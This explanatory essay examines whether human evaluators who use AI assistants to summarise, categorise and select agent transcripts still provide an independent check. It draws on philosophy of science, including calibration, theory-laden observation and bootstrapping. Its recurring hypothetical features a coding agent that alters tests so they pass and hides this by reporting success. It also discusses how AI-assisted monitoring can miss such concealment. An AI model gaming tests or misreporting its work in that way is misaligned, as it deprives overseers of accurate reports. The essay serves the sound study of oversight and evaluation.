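# Independent human evaluation of AI systems by people who rely on AI tools

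## What it means to check an AI system independently while using AI

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do, how reliably it does it, and whether it does anything its developers or users would not accept. Evaluators work in AI companies, government institutes, universities and audit firms. Much of the material they judge is text, including answers to questions, computer code and the transcripts of agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, and its transcript records what it wrote, what it did and what results it got back. Evaluators now often use a second AI tool to condense this material, suggest what to look for, or pick out the parts worth reading.

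Three terms can help answer whether a person's verdict still counts as an independent check when they use AI. The evaluated system is the model or product being judged. The assistant is the AI tool that the human evaluator uses. Independence is the degree to which the evaluator's errors are unconnected with those of the evaluated system and the assistant. Independence alone is worth little, because someone who judges every transcript by tossing a coin makes errors unconnected with anyone else's but is useless as a check. A human check is valuable when the evaluator is competent and makes errors in different places from the AI.

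### Why evaluators use assistants

The most obvious reason to use AI when checking an AI system is the amount of text to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software for reading agent transcripts and demonstrates it on a single run in which an agent worked on a machine-learning research problem. The agent and its sub-agents generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. That is nearly ten million words at the usual rate of three words to four tokens, and 89 percent of the tokens came from the sub-agents. In a transcript this long, the reader also has to connect events that are far apart. The reading takes subject knowledge that few people have, and, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the transcripts or to the pace at which new models appear.

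Watching an agent live is no easier, because its intermediate steps arrive faster than a person can meaningfully review them, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible when agents take long chains of actions, and lists AI-assisted oversight among the alternatives. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise reading some transcripts of finished runs in full, sampling others, and using language models to scan the bulk of them for cases that a person should look at.

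An AI judge, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) or an "autograder", is a model that scores or labels another model's output. It acts as an assistant when a person looks at its labels and then decides. If nobody looks at the labels, there is no human verdict whose independence could be in doubt.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI help so that people can judge systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The difference matters here because an evaluator who only lacks time can still check any one summary against the transcript,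 while an evaluator who lacks the skill to follow the transcript has to take the assistant's reading largely on trust.

### Summary, framing and selection

A hypothetical case shows how an AI assistant can help an evaluator and how that help can go wrong. A company has let a coding agent carry out 10,000 tasks and has kept the transcripts. In 100 of them, the agent could not make its program pass a test, so it altered the test and hid this by reporting success. The evaluator has time to read 200 transcripts. An assistant summarises all 10,000, proposes categories for sorting the agent's behaviour, and selects 200 transcripts for the evaluator to read. Those 200 include 60 of the 100 with a hidden failure.

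An evaluator who reads a summary instead of the full transcript may miss the altered test. The summary can omit it, since it may take up only one line among thousands, or soften it. "The agent adjusted the test configuration and completed the task" is accurate, but a reader in a hurry will pass over it. Anyone who opens the transcript can still find the line, but nothing in the summary gives the evaluator a reason to look. Pilditch and colleagues add that an AI judge produces more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and makes errors that are hard to verify. Model-assisted reading can therefore make an evaluation more opaque.

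An AI assistant can influence an evaluation by framing the question the evaluator asks. Suppose the assistant proposes four categories for an agent's runs: task completed, tool error, refusal, and out of time. A run in which the agent altered the test and reported success goes under "task completed", which may even be the correct label under that scheme. The evaluator could check all 10,000 labels, find every one correct, and never ask whether the agent's report was honest. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes this kind of influence in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It explains that a system's outputs set out the available choices and may steer the process before the person decides anything. A bad framing is harder to notice than a bad summary because it can mislead without containing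 a false statement. Philosophers of science call a more general form of this problem theory-ladenness, meaning that what people observe, or how they describe it, depends on their prior assumptions.

Framing also encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. An evaluator who has accepted the suggestion that most failures are tool errors will look for tool errors, find some, and take this as proof that the categories are right.

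Selection determines which items the evaluator sees. In their work on cybersecurity tests, Dubois and colleagues looked for runs in which a model had refused to continue by searching for expressions such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading by hand revealed other clear refusals that contained none of these expressions. A language model selects with more discrimination than a list of keywords, but someone who reads only what it selects still cannot see what it left out.

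Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in reading the 200 transcripts that the assistant forwarded, she finds only 60 of the 100 failures in the full set of 10,000. The other 40 are among the 9,800 transcripts she never opens, so reading the 200 with more care or expertise would not reveal them. A second perfect reader of the same 200 would find the same 60, so their agreement is not evidence about the rest. If the evaluator takes 60 as the total, she reports a failure rate of 0.6 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. She cannot detect this error from the transcripts she has read; somebody has to sample the ones that the assistant did not forward.

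The assistant is still useful. Its selection of 200 transcripts contained 60 failures, while 200 drawn at random would contain two on average. But a random draw misses failures by chance, so the ones it misses resemble the ones it finds. The 40 that the assistant passed over probably share whatever trait caused it to pass over them. Perhaps the agent concealed those alterations more skilfully. If so, the evaluator has seen only the poorly concealed failures, and she is wrong about what the agent's failures are like as well as how many there are.

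According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), people can monitor an AI system successfully only if the relevant information is available to them, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. When an evaluator relies on an AI assistant, the assistant selects which information she sees. Its summaries affect what she can notice, and its categories affect how she interprets it. Telling her to be more vigilant may help her notice and interpret what she receives, but it can't give her a transcript the assistant didn't forward.

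### Accuracy and independence

An AI assistant can make an evaluator right more often overall but worse at catching the evaluated system's errors. This happens when the evaluator accepts enough additional correct answers to outweigh the additional errors missed. In another invented case, a system has answered 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and an evaluator has to accept or reject each answer.

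| | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct verdicts in all (of 100) | 72 | 82 |

With the assistant, the evaluator wrongly rejects 16 fewer good answers but catches 6 fewer bad ones. Total accuracy rises by ten points, while the number of errors caught falls by half. An evaluator who accepted everything without reading would score 80, higher than the unaided evaluator's 72, but would catch no errors. Total accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a check when the evaluated system is mostly right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates human accuracy on items a model gets wrong from accuracy on items it gets right, and reports a measured drop in the former among assisted raters.

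Error correlation is how much more often two judges are wrong on the same items than chance would predict, and the same figures illustrate it. The system is wrong on 20 percent of the questions and the unaided evaluator on 28 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5.6 questions in 100, but the table shows 8, which are the wrong answers she lets through. The assisted evaluator is wrong on only 18 percent, so chance would produce 3.6 shared errors in 100, but there are 14. With assistance she makes fewer errors overall, but more of them are on questions the system also gets wrong.

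A competent person may follow an assistant into a mistake partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. The EDPS observes that people defer to a system's apparent expertise especially when the material is specialised and they feel unqualified to object, which is often the case in AI evaluation. Another cause is anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later judgements, which a colleague's opinion can produce as easily as a machine's. Mitchell and colleagues report that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own. Either tendency can lead to over-reliance, which means doing worse with an assistant than without it on the items where the assistant is wrong. In the table, the fall from 12 to 6 is over-reliance if the assistant erred on the same 20 questions as the evaluated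 system.

Even an evaluator who doesn't trust AI too much can err by counting the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already holds. If the assistant relies on ten clues and the evaluator already knows five of them, the overlap is one half. Suppose she forms an opinion from the assistant's summary of a transcript, then asks the assistant for its verdict and feels more certain because it agrees with her. If the verdict draws on nothing beyond the summary, the overlap is complete and her added certainty has no basis.

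### Shared errors, responsiveness and organisational ties

People who call an evaluation independent may mean quite different things. One thing they may mean concerns whether the evaluator's errors coincide with those of the system and the assistant. Measuring this requires many items with known correct answers, as in the table above, because a pattern of shared errors can't be seen in a single verdict.

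For a single verdict, the question is instead whether it would have differed had the system been faulty. Suppose that in the transcript case the agent never altered a test. The evaluator reads her 200 transcripts and correctly reports no hidden failures, so there are no errors to coincide. But if the assistant cannot recognise an altered test, it might well have forwarded 200 harmless transcripts even with 100 such failures in the pile, and she would have written the same report. Her verdict is true but provides no evidence that the agent leaves its tests alone. This is easy to overlook because nobody has a reason to ask how a correct verdict came about.

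Organisational independence is freedom from ties of money and management between an evaluator and the developer. Software engineers have long distinguished it from other kinds of independence. NASA, in its software assurance guidance, describes technical, managerial and cost layers in the independence of an outside verification team. The National Academies call independence the "most misunderstood" feature of this kind of verification and explain it as the team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, says that third-party assessments may add "methodological independence", which concerns how the assessors work and does not specify who pays them.

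An auditor with no ties to a developer may still rely on the developer's own model to summarise the transcripts she reviews. She is organisationally independent, but her errors may closely follow the model's. An employee of the developer who reads the raw transcripts lacks that organisational independence, but her errors are less likely to follow the model's. Having no ties to the developer removes a motive to overlook problems, but it doesn't let the auditor see transcripts that the model left out.

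### How closely the assistant is related to the evaluated system

Using the developer's own model as an assistant is an extreme case, and other assistants may be less closely related to the evaluated system. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three relations between AI judges and the models that generate training data, which also apply to assistants and evaluated systems. The two may be the same model. One may be derived from the other, because a developer adapted the older model or trained a new one on its output. Or they may belong to the same family, with a common design and largely overlapping training data.

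When the same model is both the evaluated agent and the assistant, whatever led the agent to treat the altered test as an acceptable solution may also lead the assistant to summarise it as one. The assistant may still catch the problem, since it works under different instructions and sees the finished run from outside, and people do find mistakes in their own drafts. But nobody should assume that the errors are unconnected. The same concern applies, presumably in weaker form, when one model is descended from the other or both belong to the same family.

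An assistant from another developer, with no known descent from the system being evaluated, may well be the best choice available. But most developers do not disclose their training data, as Li and colleagues note, so an evaluator can seldom rule out that one model learned from the other's output. Even unlinked models may have learned from much the same public text. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists several reasons why two models might agree. Each may have reasoned its way to the answer separately, both may have met the test questions in training, or both may have inherited common habits of decision from shared training. An observer cannot tell which of these is the case from the agreement alone.

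An unrelated assistant also has blind spots, and the evaluator picks these up even if they differ from those of the evaluated system, so the definition of independence mentions both the assistant and the evaluated system. Asking several models, or one model several times, gives some idea of how stable a label is. Pilditch and colleagues caution that neither stability nor agreement makes a label valid; someone has to compare it with the truth, which usually means an expert's validated judgement. If the expert used the same assistant to reach that judgement, the comparison partly tests the assistant against itself.

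## Philosophy of science on observations shaped by theory and instruments

Scientists met this difficulty long before anyone used AI to read transcripts. They study most things through instruments, and they usually have to check one instrument with another. Philosophers have therefore asked how an observation can count against a theory when people must already assume some theory to make or interpret the observation. Part of the problem is theory-ladenness, which comes from the observer's own assumptions. Another part is instrument dependence, which means that a finding depends on whether the device that produced it worked correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of taking a patient's temperature. A thermometer reading supports a claim about the patient only if that kind of thermometer, used in that way, indicates body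 temperature. This is true even if the person who took the reading has never thought about how thermometers work.

An evaluator who reads an assistant's summary depends on the assistant in much the same way.

### How theory gets into observations

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that experiments test a theory less simply in physics than in physiology. A physiologist of his day could often watch a muscle and report what it did, but a physicist watches a needle move and reports an electric current, and that report is no more reliable than the physics connecting the two. In 1958, the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson applied the point to sight. A trained physicist looking at a photograph of particle tracks sees a particle decay, while an untrained person sees an upside-down V with one long arm and one short one.

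In 1962, Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, went further and argued that scientists with different basic theories see different things, mean different things by the words in their reports, and differ about what is worth recording.

His evidence about sight came from the psychologists Bruner and Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards in the wrong colours, such as a black four of hearts. People reported the normal red card and noticed something odd only after repeated exposures. Brewer and Lambert, in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, agree that theory can alter what people see, but they find a strong effect only when the evidence is faint, ambiguous or hard to judge. In one experiment they review, students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall, and those who expected the metal ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it did. For fifty years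 after Galileo, astronomers who knew that some planets had moons drew Saturn with moons or handles, and none drew a ring. Expectations have much less influence on how people read a needle that points to 10 on a clear scale.

If this carries over to AI evaluation, an evaluator's expectations should do little harm when she reads an error code, but a good deal of harm when she judges whether an agent meant to deceive. Brewer and Lambert had few experiments on scientists to draw on, so even their conclusions about science are extrapolated from experiments on other people.

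An assistant's summary can introduce the same kind of distortion before the evaluator looks at anything. The closest parallel is a case from the history of physics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1875, Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes of falling drops by drawing from memory what he had seen by the light of a flash. His drawings showed symmetrical splashes, but the photographs he began taking in 1894 showed irregular ones. When he went back to his old drawings, he found that he had recorded some irregular splashes after all, but had dismissed them as accidents. A summary that leaves out the altered test resembles Worthington's drawings because it describes the run as it would normally go.

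Theory also affects what words mean. Physicists who thought heat was a fluid and physicists who thought it was molecular motion both reported "temperatures" but understood the word differently. A doctor who looks at a feverish patient may report red spots, the symptoms of measles, or a case of measles, and each report requires more assumptions than the one before. An AI assistant's categories are like the last of these reports. For example, "task completed" is correct only if the task was to make the test pass, and an evaluator who uses the label accepts that assumption.

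Scientists have often got around this by agreeing on a plainer description. The chemist Priestley believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston, while the chemist Lavoisier believed that it consumed oxygen. Both tested gases in the same way, by measuring how far water rose or fell in a tube, and Lavoisier reported the same levels as Priestley even after giving up phlogiston. In a transcript, the equivalent of the water level is an entry such as "the agent edited the test file, ran the test, and reported that it had passed". People who disagree about whether this was cheating can still agree that it happened, but only if they have the entry itself and not just a category such as "cheating".

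Kuhn's remaining claim is about salience, or what an observer considers worth attending to. He suggested that an Aristotelian physicist watching a swinging stone would have measured its weight, how high it had been raised, and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo measured the pendulum's length, its angle and the time per swing, so neither would have had the other's data. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* treats this as the most plausible of Kuhn's claims and gives a real example. A researcher studying orgasm in female stumptail macaques set his equipment to start recording when the male's heart rate rose. The equipment missed most of the females' orgasms, which occurred during sex with other females. He knew this, but said he was interested only in the important orgasms.

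Particle physicists build such choices into their apparatus. A team at Fermilab, an American laboratory, first designed the experiment E1A with a trigger that would record an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Most physicists then believed that a type of interaction called a weak neutral current did not exist. Neutral currents produce no muon, so the trigger would have discarded every one. After theorists pointed out that a new theory predicted neutral currents, the team changed the trigger, and E1A became one of the experiments that discovered them. At the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, automatic triggers keep at most about one event in a million, and physicists also keep a small sample of unfiltered events.

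An assistant that forwards 200 of 10,000 transcripts is a trigger of this kind. The encyclopedia concludes that the influence of theory on salience is not inevitable and can be corrected, and E1A supports this. But in that case, people with a different theory saw what the apparatus would miss. If an evaluator's categories and selection of transcripts both come from one assistant, there may be nobody to see what the assistant misses.

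### How a theory-laden observation can still test a theory

If observers always need some theory, it might seem that they can only confirm what they already believe. The main reply is that they need not assume the particular theory they are testing. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An observation bears on a theory T only together with assumptions A about how the instrument works.
2. If A does not include T, and T would make no difference to A, an observer can accept A without taking a side on T.
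3. Given A, the instrument can still produce a result that contradicts T.
4. So the observation can test T, although it is laden with A.

*Testability and the Unity of Science* (Roush, 2004) discusses the view of the philosopher Peter Kosso, who compares the part of a theory that helps to produce the evidence with the part that the evidence supports, and asks how far one could be true without the other. *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory* (Franklin, Anderson and colleagues, 1989) likewise separates the theory of the apparatus from the theory of the phenomenon.

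An instrument can rely on the same theory it is being used to test. Suppose someone wants to test whether objects expand when they get hotter. She heats an iron rod, measures its length, and takes its temperature with a mercury thermometer. The thermometer works because mercury expands when it gets hotter, so she has assumed an instance of the claim she is testing. If no substance expanded when heated, the mercury would not rise and the rod would not lengthen. She would record no change in temperature or length, and would find no evidence against her theory.

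She can avoid this problem by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which holds a gas in a fixed space and measures its pressure, which rises with temperature. Since the gas does not expand, the device works whether or not objects in general expand when heated. If the two thermometers agree over the range she needs, she has reason to trust the mercury one without relying on the claim about expansion. She could also use the gas thermometer throughout instead.

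Even when an experiment's assumptions overlap with the theory it tests, they may leave the result open. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil. He assumed that charge comes in equal units, but his apparatus could have shown that it does not. The greater danger in his case was that he chose which results to publish. In his notebook for 16 April 1912, he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop. After calculating a charge that disagreed with his other results, he wrote "Won't work", and he never published the figure or explained why he left it out.

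Roush states the separation in terms of probability. Let C be a claim about cells and L a claim about the lenses of the microscope. The truth of C makes no difference to the probability of L, so P(L | C) = P(L), where the bar means "given". A biologist's prejudices about cells therefore give her no reason to trust the microscope more or less.

With an AI assistant the equation can fail. Let C now be the claim that a coding agent treats an altered test as an acceptable fix, and L the claim that the assistant reliably flags altered tests. If the assistant and the agent are the same model, C makes L less likely, because the two may share a blind spot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evaluator starts out thinking a run has a 50 percent chance of containing an altered test. An unrelated assistant flags 90 percent of altered runs and 5 percent of clean ones, so if it doesn't flag the run,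 the chance falls to about 10 percent. An assistant that shares the agent's blind spot flags only 30 percent of altered runs and the same 5 percent of clean ones, so the chance falls only to about 42 percent. An evaluator who mistakes the second assistant for the first will be far too confident that an unflagged run is clean.

Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking, concluded from cases like the microscope that science needs to stay disunited, with a separate body of theory for each instrument. Roush thinks they confuse factual independence, which concerns whether the things themselves are connected, with epistemic independence, which concerns whether our grounds for trusting the instrument depend on the theory being tested. The distinction is useful to evaluators. Suppose someone runs the related assistant on transcripts that experts labelled by hand, and finds that it catches 30 percent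 of altered tests. The assistant and the agent are still connected, but the figure does not depend on any belief about the agent. An evaluator who knows the figure can take it into account when the assistant flags nothing, so the connection does harm mostly when nobody has measured its size.

Astrophysicists cannot avoid relying on Einstein's general relativity to extract gravitational waves from detector data, even though they use the same waves to test the theory. They check whether the data left after subtracting the predicted signal look like plain noise, and whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal imply the same masses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more general strategy of loosening an assumption, seeing how much the result changes, and including that change in the stated margin of error. Similarly, an evaluator can report how much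 the failure rate changes when the assistant sorts the same transcripts under several sets of categories.

### Agreement between different instruments

In *Experimental Questions*, Franklin credits Hacking's 1981 paper on microscopes with starting to correct philosophers' neglect of experiment. Hacking asked why people believe what they see through a microscope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of physics experiments recounts that Ernst Abbe overturned the theory of the microscope in the nineteenth century by showing the importance of diffraction, yet people went on trusting the images. The theory therefore cannot be the whole answer. One reason Hacking gave is that biologists intervene by staining a cell or injecting fluid into it, and then see the change they expected.

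His other reason was an argument from coincidence. Electron microscopes show small dense bodies in blood platelets. A fluorescence microscope, which uses light instead of electrons, shows bodies in the same positions. The processes that form the two images have almost nothing in common, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false dots. The better explanation is that the bodies are there. The argument works without a complete theory of either microscope, as long as the two are prone to different errors.

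From the 1950s, microbiologists using electron microscopes saw pouches folded inwards from the cell membranes of bacteria. They named the pouches mesosomes and proposed functions for them, including a part in cell division. Many laboratories saw mesosomes in many species, but most had treated their bacteria with chemical fixatives before slicing them. When microbiologists instead froze cells quickly, without fixing them first, they found few mesosomes or none. By the 1980s, most microbiologists had concluded that the preparation had created the pouches.

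Philosophers and historians disagree about what settled the dispute over mesosomes. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that agreement between methods did not settle it. The methods had conflicted for years, and microbiologists had no general rule for deciding which ones to count, so they made shifting judgements about each technique. Sylvia Culp replied in 1994 that the argument from coincidence works if one looks at the whole body of experiments. She argued that the experiments that failed to show mesosomes in undisturbed cells relied on more varied assumptions than the ones that showed them. In 1999, Robert Hudson doubted that microbiologists had reasoned from agreement at all. He thought they had asked whether each preparation was a reliable process, and had come to distrust the fixatives because of their effects on membranes.

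Culp has a good answer to the charge that the coincidence argument misled people. The laboratories that kept seeing mesosomes used many microscopes, but their samples had all gone through the same step before being viewed. Similarly, in AI evaluation, two assistants from unrelated developers may both report that an agent behaved well because the evaluator gave them the same log, from which a program had already removed the agent's file edits. Their agreement is then evidence about what the shortened log contains, rather than about how the agent behaved.

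Hudson's approach is harder for evaluators to use. Microbiologists could study what a fixative does to a membrane, but researchers know much less about why a language model leaves one line out of a summary and keeps another. An evaluator can therefore seldom judge an assistant by inspecting its workings, and has to rely more on comparison and on trials with known cases.

### The experimenter's regress and calibration

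Trials with known cases require somebody to know the right answer. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves using large aluminium cylinders that a passing wave would make ring very slightly. Other physicists built similar detectors in the early 1970s and detected none. Weber replied that their detectors differed from his.

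The sociologist Harry Collins saw this as circular and called it the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether waves of that strength reach the earth, but to know whether a detector is good, they need to know whether it gives the right result, which depends on whether there are such waves. Repeating the experiment does not help, because people can dispute whether the repetition was competent. Collins argued that evidence and logic could not break the circle and that scientists broke it by social negotiation. Weber had answers to his critics' technical points, but he failed to persuade them, and eventually they stopped taking him seriously.

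Franklin (1998), in *Experiment in Physics*, defends physics as a reasonable enterprise based on valid evidence, criticism and rational discussion. Lynch, in *Allan Franklin's Transcendental Physics*, asks whether the experiments Franklin studied provide convincing evidence against the view that scientists' interests decide such questions. In Weber's case, Franklin answers that physicists can calibrate an instrument with a signal they already know. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their cylinders, and their method of analysis detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber argued that real gravitational waves might have a different shape from the pulses. The critics then applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. They also discovered that he had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose clocks were on different time standards, so the signals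 were about four hours apart.

Collins replies that calibration assumes the known signal resembles the unknown one. He is right, but Franklin's case is still strong because it doesn't rest on calibration alone. The critics also varied the analysis and found a plain error in Weber's data handling. Collins's point matters a good deal for AI, though. An evaluator can calibrate an assistant by planting altered tests in transcripts and counting how many it finds, but she will plant only the kinds of alteration she can think of. If real agents hide theirs in other ways, the assistant's score on the planted ones is weak evidence of how well it finds the real ones.

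Physicists have also calibrated with a known absence, which shows whether observers report things that aren't there. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen for faint flashes made by particles from disintegrating elements. They reported flashes from elements for which Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and, without telling the assistants, alternated between normal conditions and conditions in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. In an earlier case that Brewer and Lambert recount, about 100 scientists had published over 300 papers on "N-rays", a supposed new radiation. The American physicist Robert Wood then disturbed the apparatus in the discoverer's laboratory, and the observers still reported seeing them.

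Evaluators can easily apply this test to AI assistants. If an assistant finds signs of deception in a transcript, an evaluator can remove the deceptive steps and have the assistant read the transcript again. If it still finds signs of deception, its finding did not come from those steps. The evaluator doesn't need a theory of what went wrong with the assistant, just as Chadwick didn't need one for the observers.

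### How thermometers improved without a standard

Calibration relies on known cases, and the source of those cases needs checking too. The mercury thermometer was checked against the gas thermometer, but the gas thermometer also had to be checked against something. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, examines how this worked in *Inventing Temperature*. He calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that relies on a law. People infer temperature from something they can see, such as the height of a column of liquid, using a law that connects the two, but to test that law they would already have to know the temperature.

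The problem had practical consequences, because thermometers with different liquids disagreed:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked those points on each one using freezing and boiling water. Nobody can tell from this agreement which one is right at 50. Similarly, an evaluator who has checked her assistant only on obvious successes and blatant failures can't tell from those checks whether it is right about borderline cases.

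One way to avoid this problem is to say that each kind of thermometer defines its own temperature. Then none of them can be wrong, but people can no longer ask how hot the water really is. Similarly, an evaluator who lets "deceptive" mean whatever her AI assistant labels deceptive gets a consistent number, but it no longer measures what she wanted to know.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one kind agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers in different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers still agreed when he changed the density of the air. This gave him a reason to prefer them without assuming any law of expansion, though they might all have been wrong in the same way. An evaluator can test an AI assistant similarly by rewording its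 instructions or changing the order of the transcripts it labels. If the labels change, some of them must be wrong. The assistant passes a test it could have failed if they stay the same, but the labels may still be wrong.

Chang describes the longer history of temperature measurement as a process of iteration. People began with their sense of hot and cold. They came to trust simple devices that showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, because these mostly agreed with the senses, and then used the devices to correct the senses. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, and the device shows that these sensations are misleading. Devices with numerical scales later replaced the simple ones and corrected them in turn. Each stage gave people enough to build the next,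 even though none had a certain foundation.

AI evaluation could improve in the same way. People label some transcripts by hand, use the labels to choose an assistant, and then use the assistant to find transcripts they mislabelled. But their first judgements need to be independent of the assistant, just as people's sense of hot and cold, though crude, did not come from a thermometer. If evaluators form those judgements by reading an assistant's summaries, the assistant's labels will match theirs because the summaries shaped their judgements, and the match can't show whether the assistant is reliable enough to correct them.

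### Tools that observe and tools that generate

An assistant is much like an instrument in that its reports are evidence only under certain assumptions about how it works, some of which evaluators can test with known cases. The comparison weakens because a language model generates statements rather than recording a state as a thermometer does.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, divide software tools into three kinds. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report a state of the world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new propositions. Common software for building agents does not distinguish between them. In one example, an agent passes a task to a second language model named "risk expert". The second model replies that the risk is high, and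 the software records the reply as an observation, although nobody has observed anything new. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering, because a weakly supported statement is treated as better supported merely because it passed through a trusted interface.

An evaluator can make the same mistake with a table of results by treating two columns as the same kind of evidence. One column shows how many times each agent edited a test file, which a program counted from the log. The next shows an AI assistant's rating of each agent's honesty. The columns look alike, but the rating is an opinion the assistant generated rather than a count of recorded events.

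Romanchuk and Bondar offer a theoretical argument without experiments. They also hold that better models cannot solve the problem, because even an ideal model would produce propositions, not observations. They are right about the software, which would still record opinions as observations. But they go too far if they mean that a generated statement can never be good evidence. Under Roush's definition, a process reliably indicates a state if the state is probable when the outcome is positive and improbable when it is negative. A language model can meet that condition for some tasks, as can a doctor's spoken diagnosis.

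Someone who doubts a thermometer can trace the steps by which heat moves the mercury. But an evaluator reading an AI assistant's account of a transcript can't tell from the wording alone whether a line it describes exists, because a language model can write just as fluently about a line that isn't there. The evaluator therefore needs either a measured record of the assistant's accuracy on similar material or a way to check the source. If the assistant quotes a line and gives its position, a plain text search can confirm that the line exists, but not that it was the line that mattered.

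### Shared training, approval and replacement

A biologist can assume that cells and lenses are independent because they have no common origin. An evaluator can't assume this of two AI assistants, even from different developers, because they may share training text. Researchers can measure how similar two models' errors are, but without such a measurement, an evaluator should not treat a second model as an independent check, as a biologist might treat a microscope built on different physics.

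A further difference is that developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. This training rewards accuracy where raters can recognise it, but it may also reward telling raters what they want to hear. A similar problem occurs among physicists, whose published values of a physical constant tend to cluster for a while, until one measurement lands far from the rest and a new cluster forms around it. According to Brewer and Lambert, physicists call this "intellectual phase locking" and joke that experimenters keep fighting errors in their apparatus until they get the "right" answer. The physicists' explanation is that the accepted value influences how people carry out later experiments.

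In physics, the bias comes from the observers, and a galvanometer gives the same reading whatever they hope for. An AI assistant, however, may change its answer when the wording of a question reveals what the evaluator expects. It may describe a transcript differently when told "Confirm that the agent reported its results honestly" than when told "Find the places where the agent misreported its results". An evaluator can test for this by asking both.

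Regnault could also compare thermometers that people had used and criticised for generations, and mercury did not change its properties in the meantime. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that AI evaluation has little metrology, the science of measurement and its standards. He adds that reliable measurement, as usually understood, requires the thing measured to stay the same, whereas AI systems change with further training, sometimes in ways that nobody can directly observe. He is writing about the system being evaluated, but the AI assistant an evaluator relies on can change in the same way. Developers replace models quickly, and when evaluators move to a new version, most of what they learned about the old one's mistakes no longer applies.

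The speed of software partly makes up for this. An evaluator who can keep a fixed version of an assistant can run it on thousands of known cases in a day, whereas the physicists who tested thermometers needed years. The resulting record applies only to that version and to the kinds of case she used. It can also go out of date even if the assistant stays the same. An assistant that finds 60 of 100 tests altered by today's agents may find fewer when newer agents hide their changes better.

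## Circular checking and trust in sources one cannot test

People can end up testing a source against its own answers without noticing, and philosophers have a standard example of how it happens.

Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge works well, though she has no reason to think so. She can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently, so the gauge is her only source of information about the fuel. Michael Titelbaum sets out how she might nevertheless talk herself into trusting it:

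1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. Because it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full.
3. She concludes that the gauge was right this time.
4. She does the same on many other days and finds the gauge right every time.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup, 2012) traces the argument to papers that Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen published from 2000 onwards. The argument is a problem for reliabilism, roughly the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that view, the gauge's reliability is enough to justify step 2, and the later steps look like ordinary reasoning. Yet Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, because she would have compiled the same perfect record if it had been stuck at "full".

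An evaluator makes Roxanne's mistake if she asks an assistant whether its own summaries are accurate, gets 200 yeses for 200 summaries, and reports that she has verified them. Her check is slightly better than Roxanne's, because a language model may give a different answer the second time, especially if it processes the transcript again. Suppose 20 of the 200 summaries leave out something important. When she asks, the assistant corrects 5 of these and confirms the other 195 summaries. Of the 195 she then marks as verified, 15 are still faulty, which is 7.7 percent, compared with 10 percent before she asked.

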